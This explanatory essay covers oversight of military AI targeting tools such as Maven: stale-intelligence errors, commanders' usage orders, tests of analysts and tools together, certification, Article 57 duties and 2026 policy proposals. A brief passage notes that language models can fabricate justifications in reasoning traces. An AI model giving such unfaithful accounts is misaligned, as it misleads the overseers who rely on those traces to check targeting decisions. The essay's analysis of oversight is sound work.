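Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building's use is military or civilian. Central Command has added more open-source information and strengthened procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

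The open-source information may be the most valuable addition, because it can contradict the military's own records. Some targeting experts have suggested using software to compare those records with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatches to a person. This would have a fair chance of catching a school with a website, but a mosque's evening class or a family sheltering in an empty barracks might leave no trace online. The software should therefore treat a civilian listing as a reason to stop, but not treat the lack of one as clearance.

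Maven still can't correct the authoritative database, and for good reason, since a tool that could rewrite official records might replace a correct entry with a wrong one. But if a flag stays in Maven, people using other systems won't see it, just as they didn't see the 2019 note, which was correct. Each flag needs a person who must either correct the official entry or record why that entry is right.

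A revised US targeting document from April, unpublished but seen by Bloomberg, addresses part of this problem. According to Manson, it calls for the whole targeting system to share standardized intelligence and avoid depending on local databases. It also acknowledges that there is no single established solution.

More AI checking could also increase the reliance on AI that investigators reportedly criticized. If staff wrongly expected Maven to catch stale intelligence before it had a feature to do so, they will expect it even more now. Central Command has published no figures on how many known errors the new checks find or how many valid targets they flag. The command could test the checks by planting old errors, including the Minab entry, among real records. An alert won't help if a commander can bypass it for expediency without giving a reason.

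Officers also need to learn what went wrong, but progress has been slow. Analysts finished the first two stages of the standard damage assessment within a week of the strike. As of early July, nobody had asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the third stage, in which its analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said Central Command had also let only a handful of officers see the information from interviews with those involved, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid mistakes.

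A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because people with no part in the strike needed to review the case. The official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved many layers. The need for independence is a good reason to keep the agency from judging its own work, but a weaker reason to withhold a practical warning, such as "check the age of every entry near a town," from officers who were still choosing targets.

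## Rules, tests and orders that set the limits

A warning such as "check the age of every entry near a town" is most useful if a commander turns it into an order before fighting starts. To write a good order, the commander needs tests of both the tool and the people who use it. The order also can't permit anything the law or higher policy forbids.

### The commander's order

CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, the longer 2025 version of Probasco and colleagues' paper, advises commanders to decide when, where and in what context staff may use a tool. Commanders should be able to reverse that decision, and should adjust or end the tool's use when changed conditions would affect its performance. They should also consider whether the unit has the training and written procedures to use it well.

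Armed forces already set such limits for weapons. CSET gives the example of the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that defends ships against missiles. It can fire by itself, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions and a well-known protocol.

An order for one surveillance task might look like this, with invented figures.

| Part of the order | Example |
|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Find and count vehicles, to decide where to send drones. No label supports a strike until an analyst confirms it |
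| **Time and place** | The northern valley, March 1 to 14 |
| **Tested conditions** | Daylight cameras, no snow, cloud cover of up to 40 percent |
| **Users** | Analysts who have passed the unit's test on this version of the tool |
| **Confidence** | Labels at 90 percent or higher go on the map, marked as the tool's. An analyst reviews the others first |
| **Cases for a human expert** | Every building, every vehicle near houses, and every question about the enemy's intentions |
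| **Suspension** | Snow, a new camera, a software update, or at least six wrong labels in a daily check of 50 |
| **Authority to suspend** | Any analyst on duty. Only the intelligence officer may restart the tool |

The purpose matters most, because staff could easily use a label to justify a strike when it was only meant to guide a drone.

The line about users reflects another CSET warning, that a language-model tool for summarizing reports may suit a trained intelligence officer but not a senior commander, who may lack the background to spot what it left out or made up.

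For the daily check, an analyst would compare 50 random high-confidence labels with the footage. If the tool is normally right 95 percent of the time, chance alone would produce six or more errors on about one day in 26. If its accuracy fell to 80 percent, the check would find six or more errors, and so catch the drop, on 95 percent of days. At ten minutes per label, the check would take more than eight hours of an analyst's time, which is a lot for a small staff, but it would give the commander a current accuracy figure for this valley.

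The order should also state how the staff will work without the tool. If snow arrives during an offensive and nobody has decided which tasks to drop, people will be tempted to leave the tool running.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose a similar approach for military robots. They argue that the usual standard, "meaningful human control," assumes that people manage machines in detail. Under their approach, commanders would state their intent, set constraints and monitor results, while keeping responsibility, authority and accountability.

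This fits analysis tools fairly well, since nobody can check thousands of labels one by one. But the doctrine behind it, mission command, relies on subordinates who understand why they received an order. A lieutenant sent to count vehicles would probably also report that refugees had set up camp in the valley, while a vehicle detector would only count the refugees' cars.

### Testing people and tool together

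A tool's accuracy doesn't show how well a staff will do with it, so a unit should test the staff and the tool together. Analysts would work through cases with known answers, some with the tool and some without, under realistic time limits. For example, they might classify 400 buildings as military or civilian, half photographed in clear weather and half in snow.

| | Clear weather | Snow | All cases |
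|---|---|---|---|
| **Analysts alone: correct** | 160 of 200 (80%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 310 of 400 (78%) |
| **Tool alone: correct** | 180 of 200 (90%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |
| **Analysts with the tool: correct** | 177 of 200 (89%) | 132 of 200 (66%) | 309 of 400 (77%) |
| **Over-reliance: wrong advice followed** | 14 of 20 (70%) | 56 of 80 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| **Under-reliance: right advice rejected** | 9 of 180 (5%) | 12 of 120 (10%) | 21 of 300 (7%) |

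The tool helps the analysts in clear weather and harms their work in snow, although it seems to make almost no difference in the last column. The analysts are equally likely to follow wrong advice in both conditions, but they receive four times as much of it in snow. The commander could therefore authorize the tool for clear weather only.

The unit should also count separately how often analysts mistake a school for a barracks, since that error can get children killed.

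The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June order on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those the system was not intended for. The snow cases in the example test robustness. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls for testing AI against battlefield conditions absent from its training.

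A software update calls for a new test even if the new version is more accurate, because analysts may miss more of its errors. Suppose the old version mislabels 10 of 100 buildings, and all 10 are farms. Analysts have learned to catch eight of those errors, so two remain. The new version mislabels only seven buildings, three farms and four schools. If analysts catch two of the farms but have no reason to suspect the schools, five errors remain.

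Small tests also reveal little about rare errors. If a staff rechecks 300 approved targets and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 percent. On a first-day list of 1,000 targets, that rate would produce ten errors.

### Certification and accreditation

CSET recommends formal qualifications for operators, with rigorous exams for those whose tools support lethal decisions. Leaders should also certify, frequently or even continuously, that the whole unit can carry out the commander's intent with the tool. Units would log how well the tool works and share the results with data scientists and testing experts.

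CSET also proposes giving units a responsible AI officer, similar to a safety officer, who would advise operators and report incidents to a central repository. It wants the military to publish at least some of those reports so that other armed forces and civilian users can avoid the same mistakes.

CSET calls the training program at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency an early leader in qualifying users. In 2024, the agency also announced a pilot to accredit AI models that analyze imagery and other geographic data. Units would still have to test an accredited model under their own conditions.

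The US is developing wider standards. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, cites a provision of the 2026 defense act under which a Pentagon team will develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. NSPM-11 separately ordered standard testing methods within 120 days, by October 3, 2026. Officials would review the methods before publishing them "where appropriate", so some may stay secret.

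The Pentagon has had trouble carrying out its existing policies. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The division that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten positions as of February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan were still incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because staff were busy writing guidance on generative AI.

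In November, the Pentagon renamed the parent organization the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts urged the office to give the public more information, as its predecessor had. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a tool's certification is based on a serious test.

### The duty to verify a target

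The law of war also applies, whatever a certificate or order permits. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. If they doubt whether a school or house has a military use, Article 52 requires them to presume that it doesn't.

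The UK is a party to the protocol. The US isn't, but its law-of-war manual also calls for feasible precautions to verify targets.

The duty is the same whether a person or a tool found the target. But the treaty doesn't specify how many people must review a target, for how long, or how much of the checking software may do. "Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A platoon under fire can do much less checking than a headquarters choosing targets for a war its own side will start.

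AI can make more checks feasible. If software can compare a target with public maps and business listings in seconds, a headquarters will struggle to argue that it had no time to check.

It's harder to say whether a lack of time can excuse skipping a check. A critic could argue that a commander who approves 1,000 targets with only enough staff to examine 300 has created the staff shortage. A defender could reply that the law doesn't tell a force how fast to fight, and that a slower campaign may give the enemy time to kill more people. The defender's argument is weaker when the target is a building, since that strike can usually wait.

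### Which policies cover analysis tools

The best-known US policy in this area is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the department first issued it in 2012. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sets testing requirements. But the directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems.

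Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this leaves out analysis tools. In their view, policymakers have paid these tools too little attention because they wrongly assume that human judgment is safe as long as a person authorizes the strike. By then, the tool has already shaped which targets and options the person considers.

The directive can apply to one use of a recognition model and not another. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that identify potential targets and point them out to an operator. The directive doesn't apply if a headquarters runs the same model on a screen with no weapon attached.

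Analysis tools still fall under the law of war, the targeting manuals and the Pentagon's general AI policies. NSPM-11 also ordered a new policy, due within 90 days, to govern AI in all national security systems. It rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era order whose accompanying framework set minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI. The new policy may affect a tool such as Maven more than a new weapons directive would.

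NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon the same 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, with yearly reviews afterward. Small Wars Journal (2026) suggested that the update might relax the requirements for human judgment in lower-risk uses. It isn't clear from public information whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the US wording with British and NATO standards. The UK's main rulebook, Joint Service Publication 936, covers AI throughout defence and requires senior officers to take responsibility for it. In 2023 the US launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. The declaration expressly includes decision-support systems and calls for training that reduces automation bias.

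| Rule | What it requires | Covers analysis tools? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Additional Protocol I** | Everything feasible to verify a target | Yes, when they inform an attack | Binding on its parties |
| **US Directive 3000.09** | Appropriate human judgment over the use of force | Only as part of a weapon system | 2023 text; unclear whether the update is out |
| **UK JSP 936** | "Appropriate human oversight" | Yes | Policy; current version dated November 2024 |
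| **NATO principles** | Appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility | Yes | Policy since 2021, revised in 2024 |
| **Political Declaration** | Well-defined uses, rigorous testing and training | Yes | Not legally binding |

The British and NATO standards are broader than the US directive, but not much more precise. An officer who reads that oversight must be "appropriate" still doesn't know whether to spend ten seconds or ten minutes on a target. Commanders largely have to fill in that detail themselves, which is another reason to put it in a written order.

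### Proposals from 2026

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, raised the gap in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after NSPM-11. He asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly-fire incidents caused by autonomous weapons or by targeting recommendations from decision-support systems. He also asked which civilian-harm staff were responsible for addressing the risks from both.

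CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that directs other weapons. It argues that the decision to kill is moving from the drone to the program that commands it. But the new definition would still cover only systems that select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it would exclude a tool that recommends a target and waits for an officer's approval.

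Rosen and Anderson-Samways would close that gap by adding analysis tools to the directive. A named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage, and lawyers would have to review the tools as a "means or method of warfare". The military would also keep logs and readable traces of the AI's reasoning.

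The logs would help investigators reconstruct what an officer saw. The reasoning traces are less certain to help, because language models can fabricate justifications. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore suggest requiring suppliers to provide faithful traces, but a buyer would need a way to test whether the traces are faithful.

Congress has considered similar rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would require supervision by human operators, a way for them to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses and require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects essential military skills.

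The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check systems in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request would have cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the office might lack the capacity to do the required testing.

The House committee's shorter version would have the Pentagon consider many of the same issues when it updates its directive, but would leave more of the decisions to the department. As of Liang's summer report, neither version was law, and it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would be enacted. Congress often finishes the annual defense bill in December, and the final text can differ from both drafts.

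### Binding minimums or commanders' duties

People who want binding minimum checks can point out that policies are easy to revoke or neglect. NSPM-11 replaced its predecessor in a single sentence, and the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had left much of its responsible AI plan undone four years after adopting it. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that the authority to set limits on national security AI belongs with Congress.

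ARI, a US advocacy group, argues that limits become harder to impose once the military has bought a system and built its procedures around it. ARI therefore wants suppliers to document a system's known failures and appropriate uses before they win a contract.

Others would rely mainly on the duties that commanders already have. NSPM-11 bases trust in the military on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" and blames earlier administrations' bureaucracy for slowing the adoption of AI. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O’Neill, 2022), a paper for the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that more human oversight of the technology won't by itself prevent misuse. It puts more weight on training, leadership and the organization of headquarters.

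Delay can also lead to deaths. If a rule requires a 30-minute review while a launcher prepares to fire on a town, the launcher may fire before the review ends. CSIS argues more broadly about autonomous weapons that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia is already learning from using them in combat. It recommends gaining experience in training and exercises, where the US can control the risks.

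A minimum that depends on the type of target would avoid much of this conflict. For example, it could cover planned strikes on buildings but exempt troops under attack. Even ARI's proposal for autonomous weapons includes waivers for commanders and exclusions for urgent defense.

Relying on commanders is hardest to justify for testing. A commander can take responsibility for a decision, but usually can't measure a new model's accuracy in snow or make a contractor disclose an update. Higher authorities have to require these tests and disclosures. Both happen before an operation, so they wouldn't delay a strike.

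### Approval without review

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Requiring human approval makes a person responsible for each strike, but it doesn't ensure that the person examined the evidence.

A minimum decision time doesn't ensure it either. ARI proposes giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon engages, which might help an operator who is watching a live picture. But if the military applied the same minimum to the 5,000 targets a day that Maven can reportedly process, one officer could meet it for every target in about seven hours without opening any target folders.

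The careful review that Rosen and Anderson-Samways want would be far more demanding. If each of four stages took ten minutes, reviewing 5,000 targets would require about 280 people working twelve-hour shifts. A headquarters without that many people would have to approve fewer targets. Supporters may see that reduction as the purpose of the rule, while opponents may see it as the main reason to reject it.

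Approval can also become automatic when the officer sees only a summary. Scherrenburg, in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, describes systems that act without human input when every signal on a dashboard is green. He warns that such systems can fail in circumstances their designers didn't foresee. A commander who approves every target whose signals are all green adds little protection against such failures.

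Requiring a written reason may help, but a language model can now draft a convincing one in seconds. A better rule would require specific details, such as the date of the latest image and what the officer saw in it. Software could also block approval until the officer has opened the image, although it can't make the officer look carefully.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether an officer reviews targets carefully, because one who approves 99 in 100 may be careless or may have an excellent tool. Staff could test this by hiding 20 known errors in an exercise list of 1,000 targets. An officer who catches 18 of them is providing a useful check. If the officer catches only two, headquarters should give each reviewer fewer targets or better evidence, then repeat the exercise.
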